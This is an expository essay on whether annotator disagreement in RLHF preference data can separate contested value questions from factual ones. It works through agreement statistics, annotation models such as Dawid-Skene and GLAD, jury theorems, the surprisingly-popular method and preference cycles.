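# Using Annotator Disagreement to Tell Contested Questions from Factual Ones

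## Disagreement in human feedback and what it is asked to reveal

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgments. They pay annotators to read a prompt with two or more candidate answers and record which answer is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind of answer annotators prefer. Annotators often disagree, and engineers have mostly treated this as a defect in the data. Some researchers think part of this disagreement is informative, because a prompt that divides annotators may involve moral, political or religious values, and the assistant may need to handle it differently from a question of fact. Such prompts are hard to identify because people also disagree over many things besides values.

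Take four prompts, and suppose that five annotators compare two answers to each and vote 3 to 2 every time.

A user asks whether Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles. One answer is yes and the other is no, and three annotators pick "no" because Nevada is inland of California. But Reno is further west than Los Angeles, and the assistant should give the correct answer regardless of how the annotators voted.

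Suppose that on a Wednesday, a user asks for a message inviting colleagues to lunch "next Friday". One draft sets the lunch for two days later, and another sets it for nine days later. Annotators who disagree about which draft is better differ only about what the user meant, so the assistant should ask, or pick a date and state the assumption.

A user asks how bicycle gears work and gets either four sentences or a page of headings and bullet points. Some annotators prefer the short version and others the long one. Neither group is wrong, and the choice matters little. The assistant should follow the user's preference if it knows it, and otherwise use a sensible default.

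Say a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and five annotators compare an answer arguing that it is with one arguing that it isn't. If three of them prefer one answer and training favors it, the assistant will present their opinion as fact. A better answer sets out the main positions and the reasons for them, without hedging on the facts they draw on, such as what biologists know about pain in animals.

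OpenAI asks much the same of its models in its published rules. The earlier list, set out in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions when appropriate, and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The October 2026 revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on judgment in situations that instructions do not address. To follow rules like these, a model must be able to tell the four prompts apart, but the vote count is the same for all of them.

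### From votes to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides RLHF into three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then have that model write several answers to each prompt, collect human comparisons of them, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Companies repeat the cycle as new data comes in.

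Annotators can rate single answers, rank several answers, or choose between two answers to the same prompt, known as a preference pair. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia had annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people rated every answer, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators per pair to grade their preference from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), or to reject both answers. It is normal to have so few annotators per item. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering guide, puts the price of a human comparison at $2 to $5, and a large project needs hundreds of thousands of pairs.

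The usual reward model rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Each answer gets a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of about 0.4 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 60 percent, the same share as the majority in a 3 to 2 vote. Engineers train the model to make the recorded winners as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser). Each answer to a prompt receives a single score, which is the same for all annotators.

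A standard preference pair has one winner, so dataset builders have to merge the annotators' votes. Majority vote is the common method, but many teams also filter out disagreement. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a pipeline with three annotators per pair that discards pairs with less than 70 percent agreement. Two out of three is 67 percent, so a single dissenting vote is enough to exclude the pair. The procedure for HelpSteer3-Preference is less strict, but it can hide disagreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three votes closest to one another, dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. If five annotators vote +1, +1, +1, −2 and −2, the procedure drops the two −2 votes and records a 3 to 2 split as a unanimous mild preference.

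Other teams resolve disagreements through discussion. *Cheems* (2025) describes a pipeline for Chinese-language reward models in which two annotators who disagree must discuss the case until they agree under written guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Cases they cannot resolve are escalated, ultimately to the algorithm developers.

This cleaning has a practical justification. The HelpSteer2 team and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations, and a reward model trained on the roughly ten thousand remaining pairs reached 92.0 percent on a standard benchmark, the best published score in June 2024. The same team acknowledged that annotators can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" as well as because they misunderstand the task, and the filter removes both kinds of disagreement.

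### Facts, values and contested questions

A *factual question* is one whose answer depends on evidence, even if people disagree on the answer or the evidence is not yet sufficient. A *contested question* is one that informed people can answer differently without any of them making an error of fact or reasoning. A *value-laden prompt* is one whose best answer depends partly on moral, political or religious values. A factual question can also be contested or value-laden, and a value-laden prompt is not necessarily contested.

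Annotators can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives the example of who won the 2020 US presidential election, on which a politically mixed group might well split. Coyne, a philosopher, thinks the public should have a say in whether a model answers or declines, since declining raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A vote between an answer and a refusal therefore mixes the factual question of who won with the value question of whether the model should answer.

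Many values, however, are widely shared. Annotators will agree about whether it is acceptable to torture a child for amusement, though only a moral judgment can settle the question. A detector based on disagreement will not flag such prompts. This is correct if the goal is to find contested questions, but it would make the detector a poor tool for finding value-laden ones.

Nobody can yet answer some factual questions, such as whether anything lives under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. If two annotators favor a confident yes and three a confident no, one group is wrong, but more careful annotation won't show which. The right answer is to report the state of the evidence. The bicycle prompt is contested in the sense that no choice of length is an error, but it doesn't involve values.

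Subject matter doesn't reliably separate contested questions from factual ones either. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, contrast the sentence "Easter is a Christian holiday" with one ranking religions by how peaceful they are. Both are about religion, but only the second makes a value judgment.

### Missing information and differing perspectives

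The "next Friday" prompt belongs to a separate class, *ambiguity*, in which a text or task allows more than one reading because information is missing. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguity from what they call polyphony, where the meaning is clear and several perspectives on it are valid. They treat the two as independent dimensions, which gives four combinations, and illustrate each with a hate speech annotation task.

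A call to exclude a group from society is neither ambiguous nor polyphonic, and a model can give the one valid label. A sentence about taking a "bitch" out is ambiguous because the word may be a slur or refer to a dog, and the model should work out the possible readings. "I hate boomers" is clear but polyphonic, because people differ on whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. Here the model should represent the different perspectives and recognize what gives rise to them. "Wow, they are such a great community" is both ambiguous and polyphonic, because it may be sarcastic, and readers who take it as sarcasm may still differ on how serious it is.

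The scheme classifies two of the opening prompts well. "Next Friday" is ambiguous and calls for a question, while the meat prompt is polyphonic and calls for several positions. But the scheme puts the bicycle prompt in the same quadrant as the meat prompt, because it counts both tastes and moral convictions as valid perspectives. A flag for values has to distinguish between them. The Reno prompt is harder to place. Khurana and colleagues describe the non-polyphonic case both as one with unanimity and as one with a single valid belief, but annotators who make mistakes can disagree even when only one belief is valid. They treat mistakes separately, attributing them to misinformation, misread guidelines or inattention.

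An *annotation error* is a label that the annotator would withdraw on careful review, or one that results from misreading the text or the task. *Human label variation* means differences between labels that each have a valid reason. Labels based on misinformation do not fit either definition well, because an annotator who sincerely believes a falsehood may review the label carefully and still keep it.

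### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead badly when one label is much more common than the other. Kraus and Kroll compared two programs on 7,795 human-written questions. Both programs were built to block controversial questions before they reach a workplace assistant.

| | Second program: not controversial | Second program: controversial |
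|---|---|---|
| First program: not controversial | 6,720 | 988 |
| First program: controversial | 23 | 64 |

The programs agreed on 6,720 + 64 = 6,784 questions, or 87.0 percent, which sounds respectable. But the first program put 98.9 percent of the questions in the "not controversial" class and the second put 86.5 percent there. Two programs that handed out labels at random in those proportions would both choose "not controversial" 85.5 percent of the time and both choose "controversial" 0.2 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 85.7 percent. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement rises above this, as a share of the room available:

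κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.8703 − 0.8569) / (1 − 0.8569) ≈ 0.094

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two programs barely agree on what is controversial. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark paper, contains an extreme case. One annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5 percent raw agreement and a kappa of exactly 0. A single rejection is too little data to show whether the two annotators would agree on which items to reject, so the low kappa is not evidence of substantial disagreement.

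Kappa measures agreement between two annotators. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures it for any number of annotators, even when each person sees only some of the items. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Both statistics describe a whole set of items, so disagreement on a single prompt with five votes is reported as the *split*, such as 3 to 2.

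Published agreement figures also depend on how much the data was cleaned first, so high figures from filtered data are not evidence that people agree about what makes a good answer. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a version of kappa that penalizes large gaps between ratings more heavily rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as the team clarified guidelines and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, then to 0.791 after a last round of filtering. HelpSteer3-Preference has 0.890, which its makers attribute partly to dropping outlying votes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for the preferences in HelpSteer2 before filtering, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair.

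Whether a low agreement score is a problem depends on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when annotators apply the designers' standards or report facts, because both give them something to agree on. When annotators represent the views of a population, there is no reason to expect them to agree. A kappa of 0.3 would be alarming in a project that checks medication doses but unremarkable in one that asks whether song lyrics are offensive. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing the kind of question, which makes it hard to infer the kind of question from the score.

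### From noise to signal

For decades, dataset builders treated high agreement as a sign of quality, assuming that each item has one correct label and that any annotator who chooses another has made a mistake. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, listed that assumption among seven "myths" of annotation and argued that disagreement is informative. Their annotators agreed that a sentence about antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus expresses a treatment relation, but disagreed about a sentence in which DDT replaced scarce antibiotics against typhus-carrying insects, because that sentence was vague. They acknowledged that disagreement could just as well come from a careless worker. They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to consensus, which is hard to reconcile with factual questions such as where Reno is, whose answers don't depend on what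 most people believe. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the field's current term, "human label variation", distinguished errors from valid variation, and wrote that researchers had largely overlooked the challenge of separating the two. Some researchers have since adopted *perspectivism*, the position that datasets should keep differing labels instead of merging them. Practice has changed less. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), reviewing work from 2020 to 2025, still describe a "consensus trap" in which disagreement is treated as technical noise.

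### The flag as a classifier

One can test whether disagreement picks out value questions by stating the idea as a classification rule. The input is a pattern in the votes. It may be low agreement across a group of similar prompts, an even split on one prompt, a *cycle* (majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A), or a set of *camps* (groups of annotators who side with one another across many items). The output is a *flag* that marks the prompt for different handling. The target is a question that people contest because of their values.

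A rule that uses annotator disagreement to flag contested questions can fail in two ways. A false alarm treats disagreement caused by carelessness, ambiguity or misinformation as a legitimate difference of opinion. The assistant then tells a user, for example, that views differ on whether Reno lies west of Los Angeles. A miss leaves a real conflict of values unflagged, so the reward model learns, for example, that the majority's view of eating meat is simply the better answer.

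Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts depend on contested values, and that annotators split evenly on 60 of those and on 180 of the other 900. A rule that flags even splits would catch 60 of the 100 contested prompts, but 180 of its 240 flags would be false alarms because ordinary prompts are so much more numerous. Tightening the rule would reduce the false alarms but add to the 40 contested prompts it misses.

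Misses can also arise before anyone counts a vote. Coyne reports that when OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, it used 75 percent agreement with its own researchers as a soft threshold. People who shared the researchers' outlook had a better chance of passing, and a like-minded group may vote 5 to 0 on a question that divides the public. Removing unreliable annotators also changes the votes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. A handful of votes is also a small sample. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the distribution of labels stabilized, though their workers chose among more than a dozen relations, and a choice between two answers may need fewer.

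Testing the rule also requires an independent judgment of which prompts are contested. Kraus and Kroll came close to producing one when they had 80 people judge whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based response, with about 16 people judging each question. For most questions, the answers leaned toward yes, but agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21. The researchers had picked questions on which their two programs disagreed, so the sample was probably harder than ordinary traffic, and agreement on everyday prompts may well be higher. Little research has tested whether models can tell the sources of disagreement apart. Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers on modeling subjective judgments and found none that explicitly evaluated whether a model distinguishes ambiguity from a difference of perspective.

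## What a split vote can show in theory

Majority voting is a sensible way to merge labels if every item has one correct answer and annotators sometimes miss it. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785 with his jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. The theorem assumes that each person votes for either a correct or an incorrect answer, that everyone has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one person's being right doesn't change anyone else's chance. A bigger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is then more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each annotator is right 80 percent of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 94.2 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 25 is right 99.96 percent of the time.

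A close vote is much weaker evidence than those averages suggest. If the two answers were equally likely at the outset, the odds that the majority is right are

(p / (1 − p))^m

where m is the number of votes by which the majority leads. A 3 to 2 vote has a lead of one, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the majority is right 80 percent of the time, which is no better than asking one annotator. A 13 to 12 vote among 25 people is no better either, because twelve votes on each side cancel out.

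Counting every vote equally is the best rule when annotators are equally accurate and vote independently. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Beyond Majority Voting*, with AI models in mind. They also showed that when accuracy varies, each independent vote between two answers should have a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. An annotator who is right 95 percent of the time then counts for about twice as much as one who is right 80 percent of the time.

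### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To set such weights, a project has to know how accurate each annotator is, and most have no answer key to check against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for patient records, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. Their model has three sets of unknowns. Each item i has a true category. Each category k has a prevalence π_k, the share of items that belong to it. And each annotator j has a table of error rates θ_j, whose entries give the probability that this person reports one category when another is true. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the probability of all the labels on one item as

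Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

where y_ij is the label that annotator j gave to item i. In words, suppose that category k is the true one, and multiply its prevalence by the chance that each annotator would have given the label they did give. Then do the same for the other categories and add up the results.

The fitting procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", starts with a rough guess at each item's true category, such as its majority label. That guess gives a first estimate of each annotator's error rates and each category's prevalence. Those estimates give a better probability for each category on each item, and the two steps alternate until the estimates stabilize.

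*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case in which an annotation model overturns a majority vote. Two annotators choose category 1, which has a prevalence of 0.2, and a third chooses category 2, which has a prevalence of 0.8.

- If category 1 is true: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- If category 2 is true: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 1 has two of the three votes, but its probability is only 0.00975 / 0.08655, or 11 percent. This is because the first two annotators report category 1 fairly often when category 2 is true (40 and 30 percent of the time), the third is more reliable, and category 2 was four times as common to begin with.

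Since the accuracy estimates come from the votes, an annotator scores well mainly by agreeing with the others. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators consistently give the wrong answer, the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies". Pullin and colleagues add that the original fitting method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1. An annotator with an estimated error rate of 0 can overrule any number of annotators whose estimated rates are above 0.

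Dawid and Skene's error rates are the same for every item in a category, easy or hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty. Their model, GLAD, gives annotator i an ability α_i and item j an easiness β_j, and sets

P(label is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i β_j))

This is the Bradley-Terry curve, with ability times easiness in place of the gap between two scores. An annotator who is right 80 percent of the time on one item is right 59 percent of the time on an item with a quarter of the easiness. As easiness, β, approaches zero, even the best annotator's chance of being right falls to 50 percent. Fitting again alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating abilities and difficulties. In a simulation with 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD got 4.5 percent of the labels wrong, against 8.4 percent for Dawid and Skene's model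 and 11.2 percent for majority vote. The gain was similar when online workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were only social. GLAD's labels matched those of two trained experts on 78 percent of the photographs, against 72 percent for majority vote.

These models are good at recovering a correct answer, but they return one even if none exists. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that such models attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators. Suppose that 25 annotators vote 15 to 10 on whether it is wrong to eat meat, and that a model assigns each of them an accuracy of 80 percent. A lead of five votes gives odds of 4^5, or 1,024 to 1, so the model gives a 99.9 percent probability that the majority is correct. GLAD can instead rate the question as difficult, which is less misleading but hardly more informative. Whitehill and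 colleagues describe an item at the limit of difficulty as "very ambiguous", so one number covers difficult factual questions, unclear wording and differences of values. Later models drop the assumption of a single true answer. *NUTMEG* (2025), for example, estimates a separate one for each group of annotators.

### From a split to a probability

A flag for contested questions needs a model with two kinds of item. Suppose that 10 percent of prompts are contested and that annotators divide 50/50 on those, each voting independently. The other 90 percent are factual, and each annotator is right on 80 percent of them. Five people vote on every prompt. The probability of a 3 to 2 split, in either direction, is

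- on a factual item: 10 × (0.8³ × 0.2² + 0.2³ × 0.8²) = 0.256
- on a contested item: 10 × 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.625

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three annotators form the majority. Contested items produce the split more often, but there are nine times as many factual ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt with a 3 to 2 split is contested is

(0.1 × 0.625) / (0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.256) = 0.0625 / 0.2929 ≈ 21 percent

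| Split | Probability on a factual item | Probability on a contested item | Chance that a prompt with this split is contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.328 | 0.063 | 2% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.416 | 0.313 | 8% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.256 | 0.625 | 21% |

A 3 to 2 vote therefore roughly doubles the initial 10 percent probability that a prompt is contested, and nearly four in five flags are false alarms. The rule also misses 37.5 percent of the contested prompts, because five annotators who are each equally likely to choose either answer will often vote 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance.

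More annotators help a great deal. With 25 of them, a rule that flags any prompt whose majority is 15 or fewer would flag 77 percent of contested prompts and 1.7 percent of factual ones, so a flagged prompt would be contested about 83 percent of the time. Even a 15 to 10 vote, which looked like near certainty under a single-truth model, comes from a contested prompt about 65 percent of the time. But 25 judgments at $2 to $5 each cost $50 to $125 per prompt, and the rule still misses 23 percent of contested prompts.

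The 83 percent figure also depends heavily on annotator accuracy. If annotators are right on 70 percent of factual items instead of 80, it drops to 31 percent. The example assumes that contested questions divide people evenly, which makes them easier to identify. If 80 percent of annotators take one side of a moral question, their votes follow the same distribution as votes on an ordinary factual item in this example, and no rule based on the split could tell the two apart.

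### Questions on which everyone guesses

The example also assumes that every factual item is equally easy. Two answers to a long calculation might differ only in a sign near the end. Annotators who can't follow the working will guess, and each will be right half the time. Their votes then have exactly the same distribution as votes on an evenly contested question. Each possible split is as likely for one question as for the other, however many annotators vote, so the vote count gives no information about which kind of question it is.

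Suppose that 10 percent of prompts are evenly contested, 5 percent are hard factual questions of this kind and 85 percent are ordinary factual ones. About 59 percent of the prompts flagged by the 25-vote rule would then be contested, instead of 83 percent. Hiring more annotators would eventually remove all the ordinary questions from the flagged set, but the hard ones would stay, so that share could never exceed 10 / (10 + 5), or 67 percent. If hard questions were as common as contested ones, the limit would be 50 percent.

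People who guess differ from people who hold firm views in ways that a single round of votes doesn't record. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a label as the product of several things: the item's shared interpretation, any stable departure from it by the annotator, how hard the item is for everyone, the annotator's general habits (such as strictness), and any slip from tiredness or distraction. When each person labels an item once, a stable conviction and a momentary slip can produce the same label. Telling them apart takes more data, such as a second judgment from the same person later on.

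### Errors that annotators share

Condorcet's theorem also assumes independence, and annotators are rarely independent even when they work alone, because they share evidence, concepts and habits of thought. People get the Reno question wrong because they share a misleading mental map. When each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, adding annotators makes a wrong majority more likely. If each has only a 30 percent chance of being right, the majority of five is wrong 84 percent of the time and the majority of 25 is wrong 98 percent of the time. A flag based on disagreement will tend not to mark such a prompt as contested, which is correct, but the reward model will still learn the error.

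Dietrich (2008), in *The premises of Condorcet's jury theorem are not simultaneously justified*, argues that the theorem can't be rescued by treating votes as independent once the shared influences are fixed. The votes become independent only if everything that affects several voters is held fixed, including a misleading map. But given a misleading map, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's assumption of competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more modest theorem for this situation. As a group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side. If they favor the truth on 85 percent of questions, favor the wrong answer on 10 percent and favor neither on 5 percent, the majority of even an enormous group is right only 87.5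 percent of the time.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to catch some shared errors. Each person answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their leading example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in their study said yes. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected most others to get it wrong, while those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Both groups therefore predicted a large yes vote. The actual yes vote was smaller than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", was surprisingly popular. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec described the underlying problem as unevenly spread evidence, with some facts widely known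 and others concentrated in small groups, rather than random noise.

Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues proved this with two imaginary questions, answered by people who reason perfectly from what they know.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
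| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have the same votes and confidence levels, and only the predictions differ. Because the correct answers are opposite, no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right.

In experiments with 490 items, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote, with reductions of 48 percent on state capitals and 14 percent on general knowledge. A test with art prices shows how shared knowledge can mislead a group. An average art professional had a 30 percent chance of recognizing a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional leaned toward a low price because they knew that expensive works are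 rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once per person. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, have since published 12,384 votes, most paired with predictions, on how to rank countries by population, films by box office earnings and paintings by auction price. Methods that used the predictions recovered the true rankings better than those that used votes alone, and *SP-Rank* suggests that such data could help train reward models.

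The surprisingly popular rule may lose its advantage over majority vote when AI models replace human annotators. Ai and colleagues inferred each model's "predictions" from how its answers correlate with the other models' answers, and proved that the rule has no advantage in that setting. They suggest that capable models share fewer of the systematic biases that the rule exploits.

The method also works only for questions that have a correct answer. Suppose annotators expect 70 percent of their colleagues to prefer the answer defending meat-eating, and only 60 percent do. The rule would select the answer condemning it. But the gap shows only that annotators overestimated how common a view is, which is no reason to think the view is mistaken. Predictions might still help flag contested questions, because people who know that a question is disputed should expect a split whichever side they are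 on. The experiments on capitals, prices and rankings don't test this, since all of those questions have known answers.

### Entropy, margins and peaks

Dataset builders can summarize a vote in several ways, and the choice matters most when annotators have more than two options. *Entropy* measures how spread out the votes are. It equals −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of votes for option k, so it is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even division between two options. In a two-way vote with a fixed number of annotators, entropy ranks splits in the same order as the majority's margin and adds no information, but with four options it can. Ten annotators who vote 5, 5, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 1 and no majority margin, while ten who vote 5, 2, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 1.76 and a margin of three. The first pattern looks like two rival positions, and the second like scattered guesses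 around a favorite. When people compare several answers in pairs, the majorities can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Entropy ignores the order of the options, which is a serious fault on a rating scale. If half the annotators rate an answer 3 out of 5 and half rate it 4, the entropy is 1, the same as if half give the lowest rating and half the highest. Variance distinguishes those two cases, but it can be the same for opposing camps as for general uncertainty. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, proposed normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU), which measures whether the ratings have a second peak. If a bar chart of the ratings has only one peak, the bars never get taller as one moves away from the tallest bar in either direction. nDFU is the largest rise from one bar to the next along the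 way, divided by the height of the tallest bar (*Are we chasing ghosts?*, 2026). It ranges from 0 for a single peak to 1 for two equally tall peaks with a gap between them.

| How many of 30 annotators gave each rating from 1 to 5 | Variance | Entropy | nDFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.0 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 5, 10, 0, 10, 5 | 2.0 | 1.92 | 1 |
| 15, 0, 0, 0, 15 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 15, 15, 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

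The first two rows have the same variance, but only the second has two peaks. A flat distribution suggests that annotators had no common idea of what to do, perhaps because the guidelines were vague. Two peaks suggest that they settled on different answers. nDFU doesn't measure how far apart the peaks are, so the second and third rows both score 1. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses an index that reaches 1 only when half the annotators choose the low end of the scale and half choose the high end.

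With only a few annotators, though, second peaks are mostly due to chance. If five people picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random, about 65 percent of the resulting charts would have an nDFU above zero. Even when two peaks aren't due to chance, they can have causes other than differing values. If the instructions asked for an invitation for "next Friday" and the draft used the nearer date, annotators who understood the phrase that way would give the draft a high score and the others a low one. A false belief held by half the annotators would produce the same shape. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* describes annotators who mark a comment as offensive because it contains a rude word, although its author meant no insult. Those annotators have made an error if the guidelines ask about intent, but both ratings may be valid if the guidelines leave the standard open.

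## What preference cycles can show

A preference cycle can appear only if annotators compare at least three answers to the same prompt and compare every pair. Even then, a cycle is an unreliable sign that a question is contested. It could mean that annotators hold incompatible views, but careless voting also produces cycles. The most familiar conflict of values, between two camps that each agree internally, never produces one.

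### Cycles in one person's choices

A single annotator can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, often by accident. Someone who guesses on all three pairs will produce a cycle like this 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular. An annotator who picks the better answer 80 percent of the time, independently on each pair, will produce one 16 percent of the time.

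A cycle can also come from a stable rule. Suppose an annotator chooses the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is large and the shorter one when it is small. Answer A is the most accurate and the longest, C is the least accurate and the shortest, and B is in between on both. The annotator prefers B to A and C to B, because each choice gives up only a little accuracy, but prefers A to C, because the difference in accuracy between them is large. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, cite experiments going back to 1969 that report circular choices, and later work that disputes how common they are.

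In either case the cycle belongs to one person and doesn't show that people disagree.

### Cycles among majorities

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. For example, suppose five annotators compare three answers to the prompt about whether it is wrong to eat meat. A argues that it is wrong, B sets out the main positions, and C argues that it isn't wrong. The annotators split into groups of two, two and one.

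| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators who rank them A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Two annotators who rank them B, C, A | B | B | C |
| One annotator who ranks them C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 3 to 2 | B, 4 to 1 | C, 3 to 2 |

The cycle depends on the fifth annotator, who wants a defense of meat-eating but would rather read a condemnation than a neutral survey. If that person ranked the answers C, B, A instead, B would beat both of the others and the cycle would disappear. The five annotators disagree about both the ethics of meat and whether an assistant should take sides.

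No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the fifteen votes still produces scores, with B first, A second and C third, separated by equal gaps of about 0.27. The model gives B a 57 percent chance of beating A, and A a 57 percent chance of beating C, so it reverses two of the three majorities. The scores follow each answer's total votes (six for B, five for A and four for C) and do not show that there was a cycle.

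### Why two united camps can't produce a cycle

Suppose annotators belong to two camps, and everyone in a camp ranks the answers the same way. The two rankings can be anything, and there can be any number of answers.

If one camp is larger, it wins every comparison on which the camps differ, and everyone agrees on the rest. The majority's preferences therefore match the larger camp's ranking, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

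If the two camps are the same size, every comparison on which they differ is a tie, so a strict majority exists only where both camps agree. A cycle of strict majorities would then require every annotator to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking allows.

A cycle requires at least three different rankings, none held by more than half of the annotators, but meeting these conditions is rarely enough. For example, if five annotators rank three answers and split into camps of two, two and one, there are 120 ways to give each camp a different ranking, and only 12 of them produce a cycle.

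Many conflicts over values have two sides. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers about eating meat A, B, C and 40 percent rank them C, B, A. The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, as it would if everyone agreed with the first ranking. Because these preferences don't form a cycle, a flag based on cycles would miss the conflict however many people voted, though methods that track which annotators agree with each other can detect it.

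Real camps are less united than the proof assumes, and members of a loose camp hold several different rankings. Two loose camps can produce a cycle if the numbers are finely balanced. Suppose one camp has 60 percent of annotators, and 88 percent of its members prefer A to B, 73 percent prefer A to C and 73 percent prefer C to B. In the other camp, 98 percent prefer B to A, 88 percent prefer B to C and 88 percent prefer C to A. Across both camps, 53.6 percent prefer A to B, 51.4 percent prefer B to C and 51.4 percent prefer C to A. Confirming such thin majorities would take thousands of votes. If disagreement within each camp comes only from mistakes that are equally likely on every pair, the larger camp still wins each comparison on average, and any cycle is due to chance.

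### What a reward model can represent

The impossibility in the meat example is general. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can give the higher score to the majority's preferred answer in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. This result doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula or any other link between the size of the score gap and the size of the majority.

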